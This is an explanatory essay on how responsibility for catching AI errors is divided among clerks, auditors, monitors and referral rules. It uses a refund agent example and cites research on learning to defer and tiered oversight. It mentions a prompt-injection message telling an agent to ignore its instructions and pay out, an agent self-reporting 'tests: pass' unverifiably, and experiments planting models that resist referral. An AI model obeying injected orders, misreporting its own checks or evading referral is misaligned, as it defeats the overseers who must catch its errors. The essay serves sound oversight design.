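# What human overseers of AI are responsible for catching

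## What a human overseer is asked to do

Human overseers watch over an AI system while it is in use so that they can catch its mistakes and limit the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when a risk calls for it. The idea is older than AI, since people have supervised autopilots and power stations for decades. The European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. People less often write down which mistakes a particular overseer is supposed to catch.

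Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) to handle refund requests. The agent pays refunds of up to $500 by itself and sends larger requests to a clerk, who reads the file and decides. Over one month, a customer falsely reports forty $45 parcels missing, and the agent refunds them all. The total is $1,800, more than three times the agent's limit for a single refund. The agent worked as designed, but the clerk never saw any of the claims because each one looked ordinary and was under the limit.

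The set-up is plausible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for companies that build on the firm's models, gives refund approval as an example of work suited to an agent. It also lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should involve a person until confidence in the agent grows.

### Noticing, stopping and answering

Whether the clerk failed depends on what the clerk's job was. People tend to confuse three parts of oversight: the duty to notice an error, the authority to stop it, and accountability for it afterwards. A person can hold any one of them without the others. Suppose an analyst at the shop must read a weekly refund report and flag anything odd. The analyst cannot reverse a payment, and nobody will ask them to explain the losses. A payments engineer can cut off the agent's access to the bank account with one command, but has no reason to look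 at refunds. The head of customer service will have to explain the $1,800 to the finance director, but has never seen the refund log and has no login for the payment system.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between noticing a problem and being able to stop it. It calls the first epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it, and the second causal power, which means being able to change the system or its effects. The paper argues that an onlooker lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button is broken. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives a medical example in which doctors review treatment plans from a tool called DocBot. If the doctors have no authority to change the plans, patients who rely on them to contest a bad one are expecting too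 much.

Sterz and colleagues add two more conditions for effective oversight, self-control and fitting intentions, and hold that the first three (power, knowledge, self-control) are together enough for moral responsibility. On that view, the people who should answer for an error are those who could have known about it and could have acted. Organisations do not always assign responsibility that way. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) deals with control-room operators who follow a strict procedure based only on automatic indications. Such operators add nothing of their own to the outcome, so their causal responsibility is zero, yet outside observers such as managers judged it to be much higher. In the drone experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than participants who had one.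 The settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that other people may blame an overseer for an outcome the overseer feels they barely caused.

A duty to notice can also arise without anyone assigning it. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) considers cases in which one party carries out a task and another is responsible for the result. The responsible party has to find out how the task is going, so it takes on monitoring that the plan doesn't mention. The study simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under 25 ways of dividing action and responsibility between flight crew and controller. The total load on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. But the simulation inserted a monitoring action at every mismatch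 and assumed that flawless agents performed it, so it measures how much monitoring an arrangement requires, not whether real people would do it. In the shop, the agent acts and the head of customer service is responsible for the result, so somebody ought to be watching the small refunds, but nobody told the head of customer service to do so.

(The word "responsibility" is not much help in sorting this out. Ijtsma and colleagues use it for accountability for an outcome. Gaube and colleagues, in a template for documenting oversight, use it for the tasks an overseer must perform, and list authority, such as the power to halt the system, separately.)

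### The terms, applied to the shop

An overseer, such as the clerk, is a person whose job includes noticing an automated system's errors while it is in use. Someone who only operates the system is its user. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also makes this distinction.

An error class is a set of failures grouped by a stated feature, such as their type, severity or cause. Examples are "undeserved refunds above $500", "many undeserved refunds to one account" and "refunds paid because the agent followed orders in a customer's message". OpenAI illustrates the last with a message telling an agent to ignore its previous instructions and pay out $1,000. A detection duty assigns an error class to a person or machine expected to notice it. The shop gave the clerk a detection duty for the large refunds but gave nobody one for the repeated small ones.

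Referral, also called escalation, means sending a case from an automated system to a person for judgment. An automated monitor is a model or program that checks the behaviour of another AI system and blocks or flags it. OpenAI calls such checks guardrails, and its examples range from simple blocklists to classifiers that look for attempts to manipulate the agent. OpenAI proposes two main triggers for referral: the agent has failed too many times, or the action is sensitive, irreversible or high in stakes, so a series of forty $45 refunds would not be referred under either trigger.

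Whom the shop hires also matters. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, or oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. A clerk who has handled refunds for ten years may spot a faked photograph of a broken vase but not know that a customer's message can contain instructions to the agent.

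### Four positions

An overseer's position in the process determines what they see and how much time they have. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, usefully distinguish positions by asking what happens if the overseer does nothing.

If nothing happens until the person responds, the person is approving each action, which Baum and Laux call a gate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, describes a run that pauses when the model proposes an action and resumes once someone approves or rejects it. The person sees the proposed action and whatever context the designers attach. Because the process waits, the person has unlimited time in principle, but in practice the queue limits it. If the shop had 2,000 refund requests a day and a clerk gave each one 30 seconds, approving them would take nearly 17 hours. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop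 for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping. It recommends pausing only for high-risk actions, with enough context to decide and a defined time window.

Baum and Laux go further and deny that someone who clicks "approve" without judging is an overseer. They require an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, in a way that substantially reduces risk. That is a sensible standard for good oversight. The looser definition given above is more useful for working out what somebody was supposed to catch, because it counts the person who just clicks "approve" as an overseer who is failing at the job.

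A person who continuously watches a system that runs without their approval can step in, but isn't needed for the process to continue. They rely on a live feed or a dashboard, and they have to act between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. That gap can be too short, as in Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking in an automated vehicle, which happens too fast for a person to correct. Even a long gap doesn't help if the screen shows the wrong thing. For example, $1,800 in refunds spread over a month would barely change a dashboard of the shop's total refunds per hour.

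A person who judges referred cases, as the clerk does, usually gets a fuller file and more time (a $900 request can wait until tomorrow), but only for the cases that a rule or a machine picked out. A refund above $500 needs the clerk's approval, but the clerk neither approves nor monitors a $45 refund.

Auditing samples afterwards gives the richest evidence, since the auditor has days or weeks to examine finished records and later complaints and to compare many cases, but by then the money has been paid out. Baum and Laux describe this kind of review as correcting the system's future behaviour, unless the shop holds payments until the review is over and the reviewer can still stop them.

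An auditor who has all the records can still miss the pattern. If the auditor draws each of the month's refunds with a probability of 1%, the chance of drawing at least one of the forty is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. But a single $45 refund looks fine, so the auditor needs at least two from the same account to see that something is wrong, and the chance of that is about 6%. An auditor who instead sorted the month's accounts by number of refunds would probably find that account near the top of the list within a minute.

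Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for monitoring to work: the relevant information is available to the overseer, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. The clerk fell at the first. More diligence from the clerk would not have helped, and nor would more training. (Limits of attention, which bear on the other two conditions, are a separate problem.)

One person can hold several of these positions. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its wrong outputs and reports recurring faults to the people who maintain it. Baum and Laux see a risk in this, because someone who helps run a process may become too involved to criticise it.

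### Nine reasons to have a person there

Catching errors is often not the reason the person is there, or not the only reason, although all of the above assumes it is. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might want such a person to play. They call the list illustrative, and the roles can overlap. The right-hand column sorts the roles by whether the person has to notice anything, which the paper does not do.

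| Role | What the person is there for | Is it a detection duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit a general answer to an unusual case, or counteract bias | Yes |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it malfunctions | Yes, for breakdowns |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | To keep people from being treated as objects | Not in itself |
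| Accountability | To carry liability or blame | No |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody did something about automation | No |
| Friction | To slow things down | No |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | To help users deal with the system | No |

Only two of the nine roles are duties to detect problems, and the corrective role combines three tasks that each need different evidence. To catch a factual error, the overseer needs the record. To fit the answer to the case, the overseer needs to know about the individual. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them. Bias often shows only across many decisions, so an auditor has a much better chance of finding it than someone who sees one decision at a time.

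Human reviewers can make a large difference by correcting a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that charged people with welfare fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. If the two sets of cases were comparable, human review greatly reduced the error rate, though many false accusations still got through.

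The roles also call for different powers. An error corrector must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need the power to change them, and someone who is there to take the blame may only need to be present. These jobs can look identical from outside. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to protect their jobs can easily argue that somebody must stay to correct errors. Because "the clerk reviews refunds" could describe almost any role in the table, they urge lawmakers to state the intended role explicitly.

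The AI Act states a very broad purpose for human oversight. As In-Mind summarises it, overseers are to detect errors, discriminatory outcomes and any other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Johann Laux remarked on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that this is quite a lot to ask of people who are sometimes the last line of defence. He imagined an employer who appoints an overseer, hands over two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and treats that as having given instructions. If the shop had given its clerk the same two sheets, the forty refunds would still have gone through. Usable instructions have to cover each way the system can fail and specify who is supposed to notice it.

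## Ways of dividing errors between people and machines

Designers have divided the failures of automated systems in at least six ways: by who is better at the task, what the machine can't do, how much harm an error could cause, the kind of action, operating conditions, and the machine's confidence in its output. Any of these can define an overseer's job, such as reviewing "refunds above $500" or "anything the agent marks as low-confidence".

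The description is usable if its classes cover every failure (coverage), each failure belongs to exactly one owner or to a pair chosen on purpose (ownership), and the owner can tell at the time that a case is theirs (recognition). Having two clerks check a $5,000 refund is a safeguard, but if the overlap isn't deliberate, each may assume the other has checked it.

| Split by | Coverage | Ownership | Recognition |
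|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative skill | Incomplete: some tasks suit neither side | Often unclear | Poor |
| Leftovers | Complete on paper | Clear on paper | Very poor |
| Severity | Misses small errors that add up | Clear | Good if the stake is visible beforehand |
| Action type | Misses failures to act | Clear | Good if the machine pauses and asks |
| Operating conditions | Complete if "abnormal" means everything else | Unclear at the boundary | Good only if the change is visible |
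| Machine confidence | Every case has a score | Confident errors stay with the machine that made them | Good for referred cases, absent for the rest |

### Skill and leftovers

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the relative strengths of people and machines. It listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. It listed machines as better at responding quickly and with precise force, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest, according to *Why the Fitts list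 has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

The list compares abilities, so it doesn't settle who should catch a given class of error. In the case of the forty false claims for $45 parcels, noticing that one account keeps losing parcels is a matter of perceiving patterns, which the list places with people. Counting claims per account is repetitive routine work, which it places with machines. A manager could use the list to give the duty to either. Refund requests also aren't marked to show which ones need judgment.

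De Winter and Dodou also cite critics who say the list ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well. If a clerk spots 30% of expertly faked receipts and the agent spots 20%, the clerk gets the job but still misses 70% of the fakes.

The contents of the two columns also change over time. De Winter and Dodou note that by 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that in some circumstances computers recognised faces better than people did. Fitts wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers automate, not as a guide for engineers. That seems a fair defence, but the clerk can't learn what to look for from a theory of why the shop has a refund agent.

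If designers automate everything they can, people are left with the remaining tasks. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but leave the operator the tasks they can't think how to automate. The result can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought about how to support the person doing them.

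When applied to errors, the leftover approach gives people a residual duty to notice whatever the machine fails to handle. An example is "The clerk is responsible for any refund the agent gets wrong." This is attractive in a contract because it assigns every failure to either the machine or the clerk. But the clerk can't tell which refunds are theirs without knowing which ones the agent got wrong, and the only general way to find out is to redo the agent's work.

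Bainbridge thought that for some systems the operator couldn't even redo the work. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule it when they disagree. Written procedures don't solve this, because they can't cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what the instructions leave out.

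Her argument is strongest where the machine really is better than the person. A clerk who reads one refund file can probably judge it about as well as the agent can, but nobody can recheck every request in a working day.

### Severity, actions and conditions

The shop's $500 limit divides refunds by severity, meaning how much harm an error could do (Meta also uses severity when it sorts posts for human review). Each request shows the amount, so the clerk can tell at once whether a refund is above the limit. But small errors add up. The shop loses $9,000 if the agent wrongly pays 200 claims of $45, compared with $4,000 if the clerk wrongly approves five requests of $800. Customers who learn the limit can also keep their claims under it.

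Sorting cases by severity is harder when nobody can tell from a case how serious an error would be. An invoice shows how much money is at stake in a laptop purchase, but a hospital can't set aside the scans on which a missed tumour would be fatal, because the purpose of reading the scans is to find out which ones contain a tumour.

Designers who divide errors by type of action list what a machine may not do alone, such as deleting an account or sending money abroad. If the software stops and asks before it acts, the overseer will almost certainly recognise the case. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a reason to include irreversible actions: AI agents consume real resources, and their effects can be difficult or impossible to undo.

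Foster also argues that agents now generate courses of action that no designer listed in advance, which limits what a list of actions can cover. Because the agent can act only through its tools and permissions, the shop can list every tool it has (issue a refund, send an email, edit an address), but not everything the agent might do by combining them. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit addresses and reissue lost orders could send a second laptop to a thief without using the refund tool.

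Overseers miss omissions too. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no money moves and no approval request appears, so the customer may be the only person who notices. The split also works badly when the person has to act without being prompted, as in the Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, that left emergency braking to its driver.

The last of these three splits is by operating conditions. Bainbridge describes plants in which normal running and shut-down are automatic while people handle start-up and abnormal conditions. The shop could let the agent work on ordinary days and bring in clerks during a courier strike, when far more parcels really do go missing.

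Clerks would hear about a strike on the news, but other changes are much harder to see. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look steady until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge recommends having the automatic system also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, and designing it to fail obviously. Even an operator who sees the change needs time to catch up. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

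A split by conditions also leaves the machine's errors in ordinary conditions to the machine. The forty refunds went out in an ordinary month.

### Referral by confidence

Many systems use the machine's confidence to decide which cases a person sees. The method comes from research on classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of several categories, such as "pay" or "refuse" for a refund. A classifier estimates the probability of each category and normally picks the most probable one. Researchers added the option to reject a case, which in practice usually means passing it to a person.

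The standard rule for using that option is Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the paper usually cited for it, describes the best possible rejection rule and how the error rate changes as the system rejects more cases. The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of the top category, and count a wrong decision as a cost of 1 and a right one as 0. If the machine decides, the expected cost is 1 − p. If it refers the case, the cost is a fixed amount c for human review. So the machine should refer when

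1 − p > c.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $50 on average and a clerk's review costs $5. Then c is 5/50, or 0.1, and the agent should refer any case where its top probability is below 90%. At 84%, deciding alone has an expected cost of $8, so a $5 review is worthwhile. At 97%, the expected cost is only $1.50, so the agent should decide by itself.

The machine doesn't need exact probabilities to decide what to refer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories with c at 0.2. The machine chooses "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, chooses "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between, so it makes the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. With two categories the top probability is never below 0.5, so the machine never refers anything if review costs more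 than half as much as an error.

But the machine does have to be right about which side of the threshold a case is on. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost vary from case to case, and points out that the probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. If the agent reports 97% on a kind of claim that it gets right only 80% of the time, it will keep cases that the rule would send to the clerk. (A language model that writes "I am 97% sure" hasn't necessarily produced a probability in the sense the rule needs.)

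A shop with one clerk may prefer to limit how many cases the machine refers to the clerk, rather than set a penalty for each referral. In this approach, which researchers call selective classification, the designer lets the machine refer only a set share of cases, such as the 10% with the lowest confidence.

### Allowing for the person's mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every human review, regardless of how good the reviewer is at that kind of case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that takes the reviewer's skill into account. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proves that the older approach is a special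 case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all errors count equally. Let q be the probability that the person gets this case right, given what the machine can see about it. The machine should refer whenever p is no higher than q. They note that a charge for the person's time is easy to add, and with a charge of c the condition becomes

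1 − p > (1 − q) + c.

Suppose the refund agent is 70% sure, so its expected loss is 0.30, and review adds a loss of 0.1. If the claim concerns a late delivery, which the clerk judges correctly 95% of the time, the expected loss from referral is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the clerk should get the case. If the claim depends on whether a photograph is fake, which the clerk judges correctly only 65% of the time, the expected loss from referral is 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45, so the agent should keep the case. Chow's rule would send both cases to the clerk.

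In effect, this applies Fitts's comparison to each case separately, using measured accuracy instead of general statements about people. It keeps one of the original's weaknesses, because a case that the person and the machine both judge badly still goes to whichever is slightly more accurate.

To train such a system, the shop needs past cases with the right answer and the clerk's decision on each. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it to choose among them all. This can succeed where a simpler method fails, which is to train the model alone, estimate the clerk's accuracy separately and compare the two figures. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only draw a straight line between the categories. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither, but if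 it is trained together with the referral rule, the larger group is left to the expert and the model becomes good at the smaller one.

Because of that specialisation, a model that has learned to rely on one clerk's strengths may be weak in those areas, which becomes a problem if the clerk resigns.

The method can also take account of human bias. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. In their experiments, deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the decision-makers were inconsistent or biased. But they simulated those decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to get. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on image classification with synthetic and human experts, and on chest X-rays with synthetic ones. These results are decent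 evidence that the mathematics works, but weaker evidence about how well the method would work with tired people doing routine jobs.

Newer papers relax assumptions that wouldn't hold in a real office. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers several experts under a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a changing pool of experts. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds the referral rule after the model is trained and links the result to Chow's rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on controlling how many cases each expert receives. Workload matters because q isn't a fixed property of a person. A clerk who is right 95% of the time on 50 files a day may do much worse on 500, and a rule that favours the best reviewer will keep sending that reviewer more files.

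### The errors that the machine is confident about

Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. It refers the 1,000 cases it is least confident about to human reviewers, and these cases contain 150 of the errors. This directs the reviewers' attention very well, since a tenth of the cases contain three quarters of the errors.

The clerk catches 120 of the 150 errors in the referred cases (80%) and misses 30. The other 50 errors are among the 9,000 decisions the clerk never sees. So 80 errors get through in all, and 50 of them would get through even if the clerk caught every error in the referred cases.

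The whole arrangement detects 60% of errors, although a manager who measures only the clerk will report 80%. Training the clerk cannot raise the overall rate above 75%. These figures assume that the clerk never overturns a correct decision. If the clerk overturned 2% of the 850 correct decisions in the pile, that would add 17 errors.

The agent's probabilities can be accurate even though it made 50 confident errors. If its average confidence on the 9,000 decisions it didn't refer is about 99.4%, and that figure is accurate, roughly 50 of them will still be wrong. The agent is nominally responsible for these errors, but it has already classified them as correct decisions.

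The referred pile has about one error for every seven files, while the confident decisions have one for every 180. At $5 a review, the shop would spend $900 to find one $50 mistake among the confident decisions. A random audit of 200 of them would turn up about one error. It can be sensible to let these errors go when the refunds are small, though a hospital might decide differently about missed tumours.

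The $900 figure is based on the clerk searching at random, one file at a time. If 40 of the 50 confident errors came from one account, checking that account's history once would reveal all 40. Chow's rule calculates the cost of each decision separately, so it gives the agent no reason to send anyone to check the account.

### Referral by risk as well as confidence

A system can also refer cases because they are dangerous, however confident the machine is. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks the safety of medical AI. It is modelled on how a nurse passes a case to a physician and a physician to a specialist, with language models in all of these roles, in up to three tiers. Each model gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for sending the case to the next tier.

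A tier proposes a referral if any one of its models flags the case or if the tier decides to jointly. The tier above can refuse and return the case with feedback. In the experiments, the second tier accepted 85% of referrals from the first, and the third accepted 70% of those from the second. An explicit refusal is useful because it makes clear that the lower tier is still responsible for the case. The system can also request a human clinician.

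Kim and colleagues found that requests for a human were associated with higher confidence, which they call counterintuitive. This seems less strange given that the score measures the model's confidence in its risk assessment, since 95% confidence that a case is critical is an excellent reason to call a doctor. Scores above about 0.90 came mostly from cases that the system rated high or critical.

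The system beat the strongest alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it scored 62.0% on a test of medical triage (deciding which patients to treat first), against 57.1% for the best alternatives. Kim and colleagues also asked six doctors to work through 20 triage scenarios and comment on the system's answers. The system got 8 right by itself. The doctors' feedback raised that to 12 without making any right answer wrong, but the other eight stayed wrong. The doctors' own answers were right 51.8% of the time on average. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate the benefit of the feedback reliably.

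The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human review (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how far to trust its handling of safety risks (−0.10). People may therefore find it easier to agree on which cases need human review than on the right answer, but six raters provide only weak evidence for this.

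Removing the first tier hurt safety more than removing either of the others, and a design with the strongest models in that tier did almost as well as one that used them everywhere. This fits the refund arithmetic, in which the first screening determines what anyone sees later. Kim and colleagues also planted models with instructions to rate risks low and resist referral. Safety scores fell as the number of these models grew, though they stayed above those of two rival systems. Kim and colleagues warn that models built on the same underlying system can make the same mistake, so a second opinion may add less than it seems to.

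The published results compare the system's confidence in cases that did and didn't prompt a request for a human, but they don't give the error rate among the cases the system kept, which is the figure that corresponds to the shop's 50 confident errors. Adding risk to the rule also sends a person the cases that the machine confidently rates as dangerous. If the machine confidently rates a dangerous case as harmless, neither criterion sends it to a person. A refund agent that was 97% sure each of the forty $45 claims was low-risk would have kept them all.

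## How a class of errors ends up with no owner

Catching the forty $45 claims was nobody's job, so nobody at the shop was careless about them. The claims form an unowned error class, meaning one that no person or machine has an effective duty to detect. A duty is effective if its holder knows about it, receives evidence that could reveal the error, and has enough time to examine that evidence and raise the alarm while it still matters. An error class can therefore be unowned even when a job description assigns it to someone.

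Suppose instead that the clerk opens a $900 claim, looks at a forged receipt and approves it. That error had an owner, who missed it. The clerk knew the job, had the receipt and had until tomorrow, and might have caught the forgery on a better day. Training or a second reader may help with forged receipts, but for the small claims the shop has to give somebody the job. (The line blurs when an owner meets all three conditions and still almost never notices. The shop then loses about as much money as if the class had no owner.)

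*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a similar gap for software that AI agents write and people approve. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it, including time, attention and access to the underlying material. This definition applies to whole decisions, which is too coarse for assigning errors, because a reviewer can be responsible for catching typos in a code change but not a security hole in the same change.

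### Five routes

A class of errors often has no owner because nobody has listed it. For example, a shop may write rules for false claims and forged receipts without thinking of the customer who gets a refund from both the shop and the bank. Automated checks can hide such gaps, since they cover only what somebody thought to test. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that the standard checks on new code confirm that the existing tests pass, but not that the tests are sufficient.

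Sometimes a person is responsible for catching a class of errors but can't see the evidence needed to do so. For example, a reviewer must confirm that an agent tested its code, but the screen shows only the words "tests: pass", which the agent wrote itself. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's illustrations, the next program only searches the agent's output for that phrase. Neither the program nor the reviewer can tell whether the phrase is true.

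An owner who can see the evidence may have no time to act on it. A reviewer who can properly understand 20 code changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each when agents submit 200. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of incoming decisions to reviewing capacity, approval becomes a formality, although the records look the same as before. They add that more automated checks make this worse, because a busy reviewer looks at whether the checks passed instead of reading the code. They give no measurements, and the sharp threshold they describe seems doubtful. Their argument also concerns whether the reviewer understands the change, and a new check could reduce understanding but still let fewer bugs through. Hiring more reviewers would help with volume, but not when a system acts faster than people can intercept it, which Medsker and Virmani (2026) call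 execution velocity in *The accountability vacuum*.

Two parties can each assume that the other is checking. A software firm expects the hospital to notice if its scheduling tool books two operations into one theatre, while the hospital expects the tool not to double-book. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that one of them advised more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022 and repeatedly heard developers dismiss possible failures as human error, and so not their responsibility. The same developers often placed a lot of hope in human oversight.

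A class of errors can also lose its owner when an organisation removes a layer of checking without reassigning its duties, as may have happened when Uber removed the second operator from its test cars. A warehouse, for example, might stop weighing parcels by hand because the courier now calculates the postage. The packer who weighed them also used to notice when a laptop box was empty, but nobody thought to reassign that duty because it had never been written down.

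### Failures outside the person's control

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human oversight into five categories, and only one of them concerns the overseer's own conduct or state of mind. It includes fatigue, lack of courage and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine). The other four are:

- faults in the machine, such as biased or unexpected outputs
- faults in the workflow, such as late notification, too little time, or too little power to intervene
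- faults at the interface, such as incomplete outputs and poor training
- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws and a poor safety culture

They apply the scheme to the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in April 2019. The detection system sent the monitoring office a short message that there was a fire but didn't say exactly where. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. French alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, so he had to phone a guard, who had to climb for six minutes to check the attic. The guard went up the wrong staircase, to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer. The fire brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

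Chiodo and colleagues attach several labels to these events, including incomplete outputs, insufficient training, insufficient reaction time and unreasonable laws. Only "lacking courage", the label for ringing the manager instead of the fire brigade, comes from the human category. The employee was formally responsible for confirming a fire, but the evidence was too vague and the check took too long for this duty to be effective.

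In their case from the Melbourne Cricket Ground, the error comes closer to having an owner. In April 2025 an AI scanner flagged two men who were carrying guns, and the guards who should have searched them by hand never passed a metal detector over them. The search was the guards' job, and the scanner had warned them. But Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the scanner may have produced so many false alarms that the guards were tired and had stopped believing it, a problem guards can hardly fix.

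The categories come from the startup consultations and from earlier literature. They are useful as a checklist, but they don't show how often each kind of failure happens, so it would be wrong to conclude that four fifths of failures are beyond the overseer's control.

### The coverage table

A coverage table shows which classes of error have no owner. For each class, it lists the parties that might detect it, along with each party's duty and measured detection rate. The table below uses invented figures for the shop and adds an automated monitor alongside the clerk.

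| Error class | Errors per month × harm | Monitor | Clerk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund above $500 | 20 × $800 | Duty, catches 50% | Duty, catches 80% | $1,600 |
| Refund paid on orders hidden in a customer's message | 10 × $400 | Duty, catches 90% | No duty, 0% | $400 |
| Repeated small false claims from one account | 40 × $45 | No duty, 0% | No duty, 0% | $1,800 |

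The last column is the residual risk, meaning the harm that gets past every layer of checking. For each class, multiply how often the error occurs (f) by the harm it does (h) and by the share that each layer misses (m₁, m₂ and so on). Then add up the classes:

residual risk = Σ f × h × m₁ × m₂ × …

For the large refunds this gives 20 × $800 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $1,600. The total is $3,800 a month, and nearly half comes from the row without an owner, even though those refunds are the smallest. Improving the clerk from 80% to 90% on large refunds would save the shop $800 a month, while a crude check that caught half of the repeated small claims would save $900.

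Filling in the rates for a real organisation takes a lot of measurement. But a manager often needs only an afternoon to find the rows with no duty in any column, provided somebody has listed them.

### Layers that miss the same errors

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the layers miss errors independently within each class, so that an error the monitor misses is no more likely than any other in its class to get past the clerk. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why this matters with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly, which is no better than having one safeguard.

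Most real arrangements are somewhere in between. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors get past both. Now suppose half of each layer's misses belong to one class that neither layer can detect. Out of 1,000 errors, each layer misses 100, including the same 50 from that class. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, both layers miss 950 × 0.053 × 0.053 of the other errors, or between two and three. In total, about 53 of the 1,000 errors get past both layers. That is 5.3%, more than five times the 1% expected if all the misses were independent.

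A third layer with the same strengths and the same blind class would catch 900 of the 1,000 errors on its own, but adding it to the other two would only reduce the number of errors that every layer misses from about 53 to 50. Adding instead a layer that catches half of the blind class and nothing else would reduce that number to about 28, even though this layer would catch just 25 errors on its own. Dung and Mai draw a similar lesson for AI safety research, which is that a technique that fails more often can be worth more if it fails in different conditions from the rest.

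The shop can fix the calculation by giving the blind class its own row, with a miss rate of 100% for both layers. So part of what looks like correlation comes from rows that are too broad. If all undeserved refunds share a single row, the average miss rate could look acceptable even though both layers miss the forty small claims.

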